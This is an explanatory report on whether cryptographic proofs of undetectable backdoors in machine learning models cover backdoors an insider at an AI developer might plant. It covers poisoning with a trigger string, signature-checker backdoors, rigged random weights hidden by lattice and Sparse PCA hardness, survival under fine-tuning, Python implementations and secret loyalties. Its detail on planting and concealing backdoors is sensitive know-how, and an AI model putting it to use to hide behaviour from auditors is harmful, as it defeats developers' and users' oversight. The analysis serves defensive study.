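# Whether proofs of undetectable backdoors apply to what an insider would plant in an AI model

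## What an undetectable backdoor is, and who counts as an insider

A backdoor in a machine learning model is hidden behaviour that the model shows only under a condition chosen by an attacker. Otherwise the model works as its users expect, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. The trigger is the input, or the feature of the input, that meets the condition, and the payload is what the model then does. Security researchers have built such backdoors by trial and error since the late 2010s. In 2022 a group of cryptographers proved that some models can carry a backdoor that no efficient test can find, even a test with access to every number in the model.

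A simple example shows a backdoor's trigger and payload. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch and added a few hundred doctored documents to the training text. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary prose, then a trigger string, then several hundred random word fragments. The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets, according to Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the work. The payload was gibberish output. The backdoor worked in every model from 600 million to 13 billion parameters when the team used 250 such documents, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, but 100 were not enough. The team tested each model on 300 prompts with and without the trigger and measured perplexity, roughly how improbable a stretch of text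 is. A rise of 50 means visibly broken output, and the trigger raised the backdoored models' perplexity by more than 200. Without it, the models wrote normally.

A backdoored model contains a rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, calls this rule the verifier. If the verifier only checks for a particular string, a defender who learns the string can block it. Other verifiers respond to a sentence structure, a writing style or a statistical pattern spread over many words, so the attacker can write a new trigger whenever the defender blocks one.

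The literature describes three common ways to plant a backdoor. All three change the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes and that training adjusts step by step to fit examples. Data poisoning means adding or changing training examples, as in the gibberish experiment. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, usually to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. An attacker can poison that dataset or run an extra round of training in private. In a direct weight change, the attacker calculates new values and writes them into the model file. The strongest of the 2022 proofs depend on a less familiar method, rigging the random numbers that training starts from.

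### The undetectability game

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines "undetectable" using an idea from cryptography. It compares an honest training procedure with an attacker's procedure, which returns a model and a secret key for activating the backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the two procedures' models apart. For years before that, "undetectable" had meant that existing detectors missed a backdoor, and the next detector often caught it. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) presents the same idea as a game between a challenger, who runs the experiment, and a distinguisher, which is any test that tries to tell backdoored models from clean ones.

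1. The challenger fixes a clean reference distribution: a set of honest models, with a probability for each.
2. The challenger draws one model from it and tosses a fair coin. On heads the distinguisher gets the model as it is. On tails the challenger first runs the attack on the model and hands over the result.
3. The distinguisher examines what it has received and outputs a guess, clean or backdoored.
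4. If *p* is the probability of a correct guess, the distinguisher's advantage is |2*p* − 1|.

Blind guessing gives *p* = 1/2 and an advantage of 0. A test that is right 75% of the time has an advantage of 0.5. A perfect test has an advantage of 1, and so does a test that is always wrong, because anyone could reverse its answers.

Goldwasser and colleagues require the advantage to be negligible, meaning that as a size parameter *n* grows, the advantage eventually falls below 1/*q*(*n*) for every polynomial *q*. Choudhary and colleagues require only that it tend to zero as the network's layers get wider, so an advantage that shrinks like one over the square root of the width would meet their definition but not the stricter one. Both definitions are asymptotic, so neither by itself gives a number for a model of a given size.

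In Choudhary and colleagues' version of the game, the defender has the advantage of knowing the attack algorithm and the data distribution, and lacks only the trigger, the attacker's target class for triggered inputs, and the attacker's random choices. The backdoored model also cannot make noticeably more mistakes than a clean one on ordinary inputs, because the defender could efficiently detect the difference by counting mistakes. Triggers must therefore be vanishingly rare in ordinary data, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out.

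A backdoored model is undetectable only relative to some population of honest models, called the reference distribution, and a proof for one population gives no assurance for another. Goldwasser and colleagues use the population of models that a named honest training algorithm produces. Choudhary and colleagues construct their own population and require only that every model in it be free of backdoors, whether or not normal training would have produced it.

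### Access and computing power

A distinguisher with black-box access can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access it holds the full weights and architecture, and in the 2022 definition of the strongest case nothing about the model's description is off limits. White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee because, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, a white-box examiner can run every black-box test and more besides. (Both terms describe what the examiner can see. Much of the security literature uses them for what the attacker can see.)

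A backdoor that can't be detected by querying a model can still be easy to find by inspecting its files. One of the 2022 constructions works on any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), and no amount of querying will expose it. Michael Kim, one of its inventors, said in Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* that the hidden part might be a few lines of Python beside the network, with an instruction to do something different when the trigger appears. Someone who opened the file might spot those lines in minutes.

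The other distinction concerns how much computation the examiner can do. Under computational undetectability, no distinguisher that runs in polynomial time does noticeably better than guessing. This guarantee depends on a hardness assumption, for instance that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about short vectors in high-dimensional lattices. The proof shows how to turn any working distinguisher into a solver for the problem assumed to be hard. If someone finds a fast solution to that problem, the guarantee no longer holds.

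Statistical undetectability must hold even against an examiner with unlimited computing power. It requires the backdoored and clean models to follow almost the same distribution, as measured by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. This distance limits how well any test can tell the models apart. At a distance of 0.01, even an examiner with unlimited time guesses right at most 50.5% of the time. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a guarantee of this type for a class of deep networks. They also need a hardness assumption, but they use it to show that people without the secret cannot exploit the backdoor.

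### Five tasks for a defender

The game is about detection, but a defender may have other goals. In the gibberish example, detecting the backdoor means determining whether the model has one. Eliciting a trigger means finding a single input that causes the gibberish. Reconstructing the verifier means being able to predict which new inputs would cause it. A defender can also try to flag a trigger at run time, by noticing that an incoming prompt is setting off the payload, or try to remove the behaviour, so that the trigger no longer has any effect.

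Kaneko separates reconstruction from detection, elicitation and removal, and limits the paper's theorem to reconstruction. Flagging should be added to this list, because a run-time monitor receives an actual trigger when one is used, while the distinguisher in the game never does.

When the trigger is a fixed string, the tasks are nearly the same, because whoever finds the string can do the rest. A cryptographic backdoor can allow some of the tasks but not others. The 2022 construction that works on any classifier checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature. A reader of the code who recognises the check has detected the backdoor, and can run the same check on any input, which is enough for reconstruction and flagging. The reader still can't elicit a trigger, because making a valid signature requires a key that only the attacker has.

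In the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study, the payload is a collision, meaning two quite different inputs that the network maps to almost the same output. Networks of this class without a backdoor also contain collisions, though no efficient search will find them. An examiner with unlimited computing power could therefore find a collision by brute force and still have almost no evidence that anybody had planted it.

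A proof that a backdoor cannot be detected does not rule out removing it either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a defender can neutralise some backdoors by adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers, provided that the task is smooth enough and the defender knows roughly how much the attacker alters an input. Their co-author Or Zamir told Quanta Magazine that this kind of cleaning is like hand sanitizer, which works whether or not the hands are dirty. Kaneko's positive result on reconstruction is limited because it assumes a defender who already has labelled examples of triggers, which someone who only suspects that a model is compromised does not have.

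### What a worst-case theorem covers

A theorem about undetectable backdoors states that there exists an attack for which every efficient distinguisher has only a tiny advantage. This is a very strong claim about detection, since it covers efficient tests that nobody has invented yet, but it requires only one such attack to exist.

If even one undetectable attack exists for a class of models, no efficient inspection can reliably separate the clean models of that class from the compromised ones, so it can't be used to certify them. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume the risk of a backdoor.

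But an existence claim doesn't establish how many attackers would use the method, whether they could carry it out on the system in front of them, or whether the cruder backdoors they might plant instead would leave traces. For example, the 2022 paper's definition allows the attacker to poison the training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues judge that this would probably be detectable, because existing defences already pick up statistical signatures of poisoned examples.

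Catching many carelessly made backdoors also doesn't refute a theorem that a carefully made one can be undetectable, and an attacker who has read the theorem has a reason to be careful. Whether that attacker can use the theorem's construction depends on what they have access to.

### The contractor and the insider

The attacker in the 2022 paper is an outside contractor. A bank hires a firm to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The firm controls the training and hands over the finished classifier, which the bank examines. Because the firm holds the secret key, it can sell applicants a tiny change to their forms that guarantees approval, such as different last digits in the amount requested.

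*Insider Threat Mitigation*, a page from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, defines an insider broadly as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, and includes accidental harm. For planted backdoors, this report uses a narrower sense. An insider is a person with legitimate access to an AI developer's training data, code or weights, and the concern is deliberate misuse of that access. Someone who puts poisoned text on the public web is not an insider. Strictly speaking, neither is a spy who uses an engineer's stolen password, though the spy may have much the same access.

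An insider can be anyone from a junior engineer to the chief executive. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting models from tampering, rates insider attacks as moderately likely and names foreign recruitment, ideology and personal grievance as motives. It singles out executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access as a business need. It also raises concerns about junior engineers, who work directly on the training pipeline and attract less attention. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that, once AI can automate or greatly speed up research in key fields, developers across the industry should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the fullest access, up to the chief executive, would gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. That argument has to allow for unauthorised modification of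 models.

Such a person would presumably want more than gibberish. One payload researchers now discuss is a secret loyalty, a concealed disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* lists an executive at an AI company among the possible beneficiaries, and reports that researchers can already train openly available models to have simple secret loyalties that black-box audits miss. Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term for models that scheme on someone's behalf all the time, with no trigger. The definition of a backdoor given above excludes that kind of loyalty but includes one that stays dormant until a condition holds.

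The proofs concern particular kinds of model and particular ways of planting a backdoor. An insider would use whatever access the job gives, and may find it easier to poison data, fine-tune the model or make a small edit to its weights. Do the proofs apply to what an insider would plant, or do they describe attacks that an insider has little means or reason to carry out?

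## How the 2022 proofs hide a backdoor

The 2022 paper contains three constructions, each of which requires something different of the attacker. The first attaches a digital-signature checker to a finished model of any kind, and this backdoor is hidden only from someone who can query the model but not inspect it. The second rigs the random weights in a type of network called random Fourier features. The third, which the paper only sketches, rigs the weights of a simple network of rectified linear units. The second and third backdoors stay hidden even from someone who inspects the full model, but their proofs cover only networks whose first layer stays random and untrained.

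### A signature checker attached to any model

A digital signature scheme has a secret signing key and a public verification key. The signing key is used to create a signature for a message, and anyone with the verification key can check that the signature matches the message. Without the signing key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing signatures on many messages they chose.

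The paper first describes a simpler version of the attack. The attacker splits the numbers that make up an input into *n* groups and secretly chooses odd or even for each group. The backdoor activates when the count of non-negative numbers in every group matches that choice. Any given input passes by accident with probability 2^(−*n*), so for *n* = 2048 this will never happen in practice. Yet the attacker can make any input pass by flipping the sign of at most one number per group. This version is weak because anyone who reads the network, or collects enough triggered inputs, can learn to do the same.

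A digital signature fixes this problem. The attacker treats most of the input as a message *w*, one bit *y* as the desired answer, and *n* further bits as a signature. The altered model first checks whether the signature is valid for *w* and *y* together. If it is, the model returns *y*. Otherwise it returns the original model's answer to the whole input. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker sets *y*, signs *w* and *y* together, and writes the result over the signature bits, which changes at most *n* + 1 positions. The signature has to cover *y* because otherwise someone who intercepted a triggered loan application could flip that bit and turn the approval into a refusal.

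The original and altered models give the same output for every input that lacks a valid signature. To tell them apart, an examiner who can only send queries would have to find an input on which they differ, which amounts to forging a signature. So the backdoor is black-box undetectable for every training procedure, as long as secure signatures exist. Secure signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert, and almost all of modern cryptography assumes that there are. By the same argument, seeing triggered inputs doesn't help an onlooker make new ones, a property called non-replicability.

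*Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models*, a master's thesis by Van Harskamp (2025), built the attack around TinyBERT, a small language model used here to score whether two sentences mean the same thing. The trigger was a 128-byte signature, written as 256 hexadecimal characters at the end of the input. A separate function checked the signature, and anyone who read the code could see that function. Anyone who read the prompt would surely wonder about 256 apparently meaningless characters, though an attacker could hide the same number of bits in the pixels of a photograph.

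Van Harskamp also built a disguised version. It uses a signature scheme whose check consists almost entirely of matrix operations, so the check looks more like the rest of the neural network. The 2022 paper describes a similar idea, a signature check written as a four-layer network. Either disguise might go unnoticed in a quick reading, but nobody has proved that a careful inspection would miss it.

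### Random Fourier features

For a backdoor that withstands white-box inspection, the paper turns to a much narrower class of models. Random Fourier features are a cheap way to train a classifier, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The network has one hidden layer, and training never touches it. The trainer fills it with random numbers and then fits only the output layer. For an input *x*, the hidden layer computes

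Φ(*x*) = cos(2π(*Gx* + *b*)).

*G* is a table of random numbers with one row per feature and one column per input number. The honest algorithm draws every entry from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The list *b* holds one random shift between 0 and 1 for each feature. To compute a feature, the network multiplies each input number by the matching entry in that feature's row, adds up the products and the shift, and takes the cosine. Training chooses the weights *w*, and the classifier's answer is the sign of the weighted sum of the features, *w*·Φ(*x*).

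The quantity *Gx* + *b* is a phase, measured in turns of a circle. Adding a whole number of turns doesn't change the cosine, and adding half a turn reverses its sign. Suppose one feature has a phase of 0.1 on some input. Its value is cos(2π × 0.1), the cosine of 36 degrees, or about 0.81. If the attacker's key adds 3.5 to the phase, it becomes 3.6. The three full turns make no difference, which leaves 0.6 of a turn, or 216 degrees, and the cosine of that is about −0.81.

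The attack flips the sign of every feature at once. The attacker chooses a secret key *k*, a list of numbers as long as the input and mostly zeros, then draws each row *g* of the table so that *g*·*k* is very close to a half-integer such as −1.5, 0.5 or 3.5. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds *k* to the input. Because *g*·(*x* + *k*) = *g*·*x* + *g*·*k*, this shifts each phase by *g*·*k*, which is very close to a whole number of turns plus half a turn. Every feature therefore changes sign, so their weighted sum does too, and the classifier reverses its answer.

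None of this depends on *w*, so the key works however the trainer fits the output layer, even if the method is designed to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake. The proof does require the weighted sum to be far enough from zero that the small errors in "very close to a half-integer" cannot add up and decide its sign.

Cryptographers call the rigged distribution "Gaussian pancakes". When plotted in a plane that contains the key's direction, honest rows form a round cloud, while rigged rows fall into thin parallel stripes. For a key that touches ten of the input numbers, the stripes are only about 0.16 standard deviations apart, so the cloud they form has the same overall width and shape as an honest one. Older detectors often search for a direction in which the data vary too much, and the rigged rows have no such direction. Someone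 who knows the key can expose the stripes immediately by computing *g*·*k* for each row, but an examiner without it has to search a great many directions.

### Continuous Learning With Errors

The claim that this search is infeasible rests on a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, or CLWE. An examiner receives many pairs (*y*, *z*), where *y* is a list of independent normal numbers and *z* lies between 0 and 1. The examiner must decide whether every *z* was chosen at random or is the fractional part of γ(*y*·*s*) plus a little noise, where *s* is a secret direction. The scale γ must be at least twice the square root of the number of dimensions, so that the value wraps around many times.

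Keeping only the lists *y* from the second kind whose *z* landed near ½ produces the pancakes. These lists have the property that the attack needs, with γ*s* as the key.

The 2021 paper that introduced CLWE proved that an efficient solver for it would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in any lattice, which is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Later work showed that CLWE is at least as hard as ordinary Learning With Errors, the older problem behind much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. These results imply that if lattice problems are hard even just in their worst cases, random CLWE instances are hard too. This matters because an attacker draws a key at random, so the problem has to be hard for typical keys, not just a few.

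The undetectability proof is then short. Training is an efficient procedure that turns a table of honest rows into an honest model and a table of pancake rows into a backdoored one. If an efficient test could tell the two models apart, anyone could find out which kind of rows they had by training a model with them and applying the test. The hardness of CLWE rules this out. The argument holds even if the examiner has all the weights and the training data.

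The attacker also has to choose how many inputs the key changes. The theorem allows a very sparse key, which could change only 100 of 10,000 inputs, or even 10. But the hidden problem involves only the inputs the key changes, so a sparser key gives the examiner a smaller problem to solve. The theorem avoids this tradeoff by letting the number of inputs grow without limit.

### The attacker controls only the random numbers

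In this construction the attacker tampers only with the random draw of *G*. The attacker otherwise runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data, without poisoning examples, adding code to the finished model, or editing the weights after training.

Suppose the bank from the earlier example doesn't trust its contractor, so it supplies the training data itself and demands a cryptographic proof that the contractor ran exactly the agreed algorithm on exactly that data. Such proofs exist, but the contractor can supply a valid one and still deliver a backdoored model unless the bank also makes sure that the random numbers were really random.

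This kind of sabotage has a precedent in cryptography. Researchers found that Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator in a US government standard, could contain a backdoor, and the Snowden disclosures made people much more worried that it did.

The four cryptographers give anyone who delegates training a broad warning: "a neural network that was trained externally can not be trusted". This is an extrapolation for networks that the theorem doesn't cover. The cryptographers acknowledge that the main difference is in how the network is trained. In practice, engineers start with random weights and then train all the layers, but in this construction the random layer stays exactly as the attacker drew it. They therefore describe the construction as a proof of concept.

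### Random ReLU networks and Sparse PCA

The paper's appendix applies the same method to a different network to show that it doesn't depend on cosines. Each feature is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes *g*·*x* and replaces negative results with zero. The network averages its features and outputs yes if the average exceeds a threshold, which is the only part that training sets.

In the ReLU construction, the attacker gives the random weights slightly too much variance in one secret direction *v*, which involves only a few of the input's coordinates. The variance is 1 + θ along *v* and the normal 1 in every perpendicular direction. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple λ of *v* to the input, which widens the spread of the values that reach the ReLUs. Because ReLUs set negative values to zero, a wider spread raises their average output and tips the answer to yes.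 The backdoor can only change a no to a yes.

For normally distributed values with standard deviation σ, the average after the ReLU is σ/√(2π). An ordinary input of length 1 gives a standard deviation of about 1 and an average of 0.40. If θ = 0.5 and λ = 3, adding λ*v* to an input at right angles to *v* raises the variance to 1 + 9 × 1.5 = 14.5 and the average to 1.52. Most of this rise comes from the added length rather than the secret direction, since adding a vector of length 3 perpendicular to both the input and *v* gives a variance of 10 and an average of 1.26. Both averages exceed the threshold, which the proof sketch assumes is at most 1. In this example, then, an outsider could get the same yes by making the input longer.

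The undetectability claim depends on the hardness of Sparse PCA. Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the directions in which data vary most. It would easily find the attacker's direction given enough samples, but with fewer, the data vary just as much in other directions by chance, and PCA can't distinguish the planted one. Because *v* involves few inputs, an examiner with unlimited time could find it by trying every small set of inputs. This is impractical because there are more than 10^135 ways to choose 50 inputs out of 10,000, and researchers believe that no efficient method works in the relevant range. Their main evidence is a reduction from the planted clique problem, the task of determining whether someone has hidden a small group of mutually connected points in a large random network.

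This assumption gives a weaker guarantee than CLWE does. Choudhary and colleagues, who use Sparse PCA to hide backdoors in image classifiers that are already trained, assume only that the advantage of any efficient test goes to zero as the dimension grows. It need not shrink fast enough to be negligible.

A crude test, which adds up the squares of all the weights in the layer, shows why a much stronger guarantee isn't possible. With *m* features and *d* inputs, the extra variance raises the expected total by *m*θ, while random variation changes it by about √(2*md*). So the test's advantage is on the order of θ√(*m*/*d*), which shrinks no faster than a polynomial unless θ becomes negligible. With θ = 0.5 and as many features as inputs, the advantage is about 0.14 regardless of the network's size.

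The appendix lets the number of features grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Even the weaker guarantee then requires θ to shrink as the network grows, and because the sketch needs λ to be larger than 1/θ, the trigger has to get longer. This construction offers much less than the Fourier version, but the authors say they did not try to optimise it, so it would be unfair to put too much weight on its details.

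### Whether the backdoor survives more training

Clients often train a model further on their own data, which might destroy the backdoor. The paper proves that any network can be converted into another that computes exactly the same function and that gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot change. This holds for any loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The new network is about three times the size and one layer deeper.

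The attacker places three copies of the network side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. Changing one weight in a copy can affect only that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. The final unit's own weights can also change slightly without changing the result. Because a small change to any one weight leaves the output the same, every gradient is zero and gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged.

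This construction requires a network of perceptrons, units that output exactly 0 or 1 depending on whether a weighted sum reaches a threshold. With units that respond smoothly, the three copies' votes would not be exactly 0 or 1, and small changes would affect the result. Engineers mostly avoid hard thresholds because a network without gradients can't learn by gradient descent.

The protection would also be easy to notice. A client who tried to fine-tune the model would find that it learned nothing, and anyone who looked at the weights would see three copies of the same network. The theorem guarantees persistence, but it does not guarantee that the tripled network would pass a white-box inspection.

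The signature checker also gives the backdoor a milder form of persistence, which is probably the more important result. On any input without a valid signature, the checker outputs "no". If its last unit is a ReLU or a hard threshold, small changes to the checker's weights don't change that output, so the gradients inside the checker are zero. The client can't make a valid signature, so the client's training data will never contain one. Fine-tuning therefore changes the rest of the model as usual but leaves the backdoor intact. Some training methods also shrink every weight slightly at each step regardless of the data, and these could still degrade the checker.

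There is no such result for the Fourier and ReLU constructions. The authors leave open whether someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in a network's random starting weights that would survive when gradient descent trains every layer. That kind of backdoor would be the most relevant to modern networks, which engineers train this way.

### An implementation in ordinary Python

The 2022 paper contains no code, and for some time it was unclear how hard the Fourier construction would be to build. Van Harskamp implemented it and the other two constructions in 2025 and found no loss of accuracy. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, by Michael Collins and five colleagues at Old Dominion University, gives a more detailed account. They wrote the whole attack with numpy and scipy, two free Python libraries widely used among scientists, and needed no cryptographic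 software.

In their main experiment, Collins and colleagues used 64 inputs, 1,200 features and a key that changed 10 of the inputs. The backdoored model classified 68.8% of ordinary examples correctly, against 68.4% for a clean model. Adding the key reversed its answer on 86.9% of examples, well short of the near certainty that the theorem guarantees. They traced the gap to one parameter, the distance from a half-integer that their program allowed. The program had selected the loosest permitted value, a tenth of a turn. As a result, the key only roughly reversed each feature, and the combined errors could outweigh the classifier's margin.

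A tolerance of a thousandth of a turn raised the success rate to 99.8%, but it made their simple sampler very slow, because the sampler drew ordinary rows and discarded those that missed the target. They then derived a formula that produces suitable rows directly, which raised the rate to 99.9%.

The team then ran six tests for traces of the backdoor. Two, the second more sensitive than the first, checked whether the weights followed a normal distribution, and a third checked whether the weights varied more in any direction than chance would explain. The other three compared the outputs of backdoored and clean models. The team found no difference in any test at the usual 5% significance level, at either tolerance. They repeated one weight test and one output test over ten combinations of network size and key size, with the same result.

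These tests add less to the proof than it might seem. To check that the tests were sensitive enough, Collins and colleagues also compared two clean models with each other, and again found no difference. That comparison shows only that the tests seldom raise false alarms. To show that the tests would catch a backdoor, the team would have had to try them on one that was known to be detectable. The tests were also general-purpose and fixed in advance, and none of them searched for a hidden striped direction, which an examiner who had read the 2022 paper would look for.

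At these sizes, such a search might well succeed. The keys involved between 5 and 40 inputs, while the lattice cryptography now in use works in hundreds of dimensions. Collins and colleagues say they chose the sizes for convenience and do not suggest that CLWE is hard at that scale. They did not reproduce the reduction from lattice problems, which provides the guarantee. They also did not try an adversary who adapts each query to the last answer, or test whether the backdoor survives further training.

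They did show that the attack is practical. Someone with ordinary programming skills can build it from the published description, and the finished model contains no "if" statement or other suspicious code for an auditor to find. They also point out a risk to the attacker that the theorem doesn't cover. Every use of the backdoor adds the same list of numbers to an input, so a company that keeps records of its inputs might notice the repetition.

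### What the key is worth

A backdoor is only useful to its owner if the key lets them do something that other people can't do without it. Bogdanov and colleagues measure this with a ratio called backdoor strength, which compares the best result an efficient outsider can achieve with what the key's owner achieves. A strength above 1 means that the key gives its owner an advantage. They point out that the 2022 paper never analysed this question, and that the Fourier backdoor has a strength below 1, so an outsider without the key can do better than the owner. They credit the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

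A particular network can have naturally occurring adversarial examples much closer to ordinary inputs than the 2022 paper suggests. The paper puts the size of the change they require at about the square root of the number of values in an input, and finds its trigger far smaller. But that figure is an upper limit for classifiers in general: most inputs lie within roughly that distance of some input that gets a different answer.

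A short calculation suggests that small moves often change a Fourier network's answer, even when they are chosen without looking at *G*. Any such move of length 0.5 shifts each feature's phase by a random amount with a standard deviation of half a turn. The correlation between the feature's old and new values then falls to exp(−2π² × 0.25), or about 0.007. The network's answers at the old and new points are therefore almost unrelated, so if it outputs yes and no about equally often, the answer will change roughly half the time. A key that changes ten inputs is 6.3 long, more than twelve times the length of this move.

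The Python experiment supports the same conclusion. Collins and colleagues tried a random fake key for comparison, and it reversed 48.9% of the model's answers. They took this as a sign that the backdoor responds only to the real key, since chance would give 50%. But it also means an outsider trying random keys on a given input should need about two attempts to change the answer.

The real key still has advantages, because it works on nearly every input at the first attempt and its owner needs no access to the model. A loan applicant who has bought the key can fill in the form once and be confident of the result, while an applicant without it would have to experiment on the bank's model first. But anyone who sees one input both before and after the change can find the key by subtracting one from the other.

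None of this weakens the proof that the Fourier backdoor is undetectable, because the detection game doesn't test whether the backdoor is useful. The signature checker gives its owner a power that nobody else can copy but is visible in the model's files, while the Fourier backdoor can't be seen but gives its owner little that an outsider couldn't get by trial and error. The four cryptographers left open the question of whether a natural training procedure could admit a backdoor that is both invisible in the weights and impossible for onlookers to copy. The construction that Bogdanov and colleagues published in 2026 gives the key's owner a large and provable advantage over everyone else, but the owner uses the key to produce a collision, not a wrong answer.

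## Proofs for deep networks and language models

Three later constructions go beyond the single hidden layer of the 2022 proofs. Bogdanov and colleagues (ICML 2026) plant a backdoor in the first layer of a network that can be many layers deep. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) shows how to hide a backdoor in any network, provided the developer scrambles every network before releasing it. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) shows how to write a cryptographic lock into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

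### A rigged first layer under a deep network

Bogdanov and colleagues prove their theorem for networks that meet three conditions.

- The first layer is a table *A* of independent standard normal numbers, with *m* rows and *n* columns, which training never changes. Because *m* is much smaller than *n*, the layer compresses the input. Random compression of this kind is a standard tool, since it roughly preserves the distances between inputs.
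- The later layers together are bi-Lipschitz, which means that moving their input by some distance moves their output by at least one fixed multiple of that distance and at most another. They can't merge two different points, or blow up a tiny difference. Within those limits the trainer can train them freely.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The condition on the later layers excludes many common network designs. An ordinary ReLU merges points because it turns every negative value into zero, so the authors use a "leaky" ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small factor such as 0.01. No layer after the first can reduce the number of values, which rules out the last layer of most classifiers. The security proof relies on this condition because, if the later layers can't merge points, any collision in the whole network must already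 be a collision in the first layer, where the hardness assumption applies.

The attacker picks a secret key *z*, a random list of *n* entries that are each +1 or −1, and draws every row *a* of the table so that *a*·*z* is almost zero. For a row drawn honestly, *a*·*z* has a standard deviation of √*n*, or 100 when *n* is 10,000. The attacker runs the rest of the training exactly as an honest trainer would. To use the key, the attacker adds it to an input *x*. Since *A*(*x* + *z*) = *Ax* + *Az* and *Az* is almost zero, the later layers receive nearly the same values as they would for *x* alone and give nearly the same output.

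### How close the rigged and honest networks are

Although the key is random and each row is normal apart from one constraint, the rigged table does not have exactly the honest distribution, because some tables fit more keys than others. The attacker chooses the key first and then a table that fits it, so a table's probability rises in proportion to the number of keys it fits. If every table fitted the same number of keys, the rigged and honest distributions would be identical.

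Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number varies little from table to table. The total variation distance between rigged and honest tables is therefore at most about √(*m*/*n*), up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. The remaining steps of training are the same in both cases, so the distance between the finished models can't be larger. Ignoring those factors, the formula gives 0.1 for *n* = 10,000 and *m* = 100, so an examiner with unlimited computing power would guess right at most about 55% of the time.

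The number of keys also determines how close to zero the attacker can push *a*·*z*. Let κ be the permitted size of *a*·*z* as a fraction of √*n*. A random key satisfies one row with probability roughly κ, and all *m* rows with probability roughly κ^*m*. There are 2^*n* possible keys, so an honest table fits about 2^*n* × κ^*m* of them by chance. This is at least one when κ is at least about 2^(−*n*/*m*). Above that limit, the existence of a key that fits is no evidence of tampering. Far below it, honest tables would almost never fit any key, so an examiner with unlimited time could identify rigged tables by trying every key.

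The distance bound is close to the best possible, because the sum-of-squares test that limits the 2022 ReLU construction nearly reaches it. Each row of a rigged table has almost no variation in one of *n* directions, which lowers the sum of squares by about *m* and gives the test an advantage on the order of √(*m*/*n*). That advantage shrinks as the compression increases, but it isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense. So this backdoor would fail the stricter 2022 definition, even though its guarantee holds against unlimited computing power.

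### How strong the key is

In the same example, the key's owner can use a κ of 2^(−100), or about 10^(−30). The best known efficient method for finding keys without the secret reaches a κ of about √(*m*/*n*), or 0.1. If lattice problems are hard in the worst case, no efficient method can get much below 1/√*n*, or 0.01. The owner's collisions are therefore closer than anyone else's by a factor that grows exponentially with the compression ratio *n*/*m*.

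The guaranteed backdoor strength is 2^(*n*/*m*), divided by roughly √(*nm*) and by the distortion of the later layers. A leaky ReLU with a factor of 0.01 might shrink some distances a hundredfold, and the proof has to allow for this distortion at every layer. In the example, 2^100 is about 10^30 and √(*nm*) is 1,000. Ten layers could reduce the strength by another factor of 10^20, leaving around 10^7 if the trained weights add no distortion of their own. With fifteen layers, the formula gives less than 1, so the theorem no longer guarantees any advantage. The paper's own example avoids this by making the compression ratio grow faster than the depth.

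The proof also allows as many bits of precision as the calculation needs. A match to 30 decimal places takes about 100 bits per weight, while neural networks usually store 16 or 32 bits per weight. Ordinary rounding would make such a match less exact unless the attacker had planned for it.

### What a collision is good for

Adding the key, or a small multiple of it, to an input produces a quite different input that the network treats as nearly the same. The key's owner can't choose the output or change the input in any other way. A loan model with this backdoor would give an application and its altered copy almost the same score, so the key could not turn a refusal into an approval.

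This could still do harm where a system relies on a network to detect differences. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use collisions to cause false matches or missed detections in sensitive systems. They also propose a benign use, in which a trainer proves ownership of a network by revealing the key. Anyone could check the claim with two queries, one on an all-zeros input and one on the key.

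*Backdoors in ML Models* (Choi and Wu, 2026), a set of lecture notes from an MIT course, distinguishes collisions from two other goals. One is to make a model wrong on a chosen set of inputs, and the other is to be able to make it wrong on any input by altering that input slightly. The notes also present a version of the Fourier construction that produces collisions. Its key shifts every phase by whole turns instead of half-turns, so the features keep their values and the model gives the same answer. For deep networks, Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could have stronger control than collisions provide.

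### The demonstration on images of clothing

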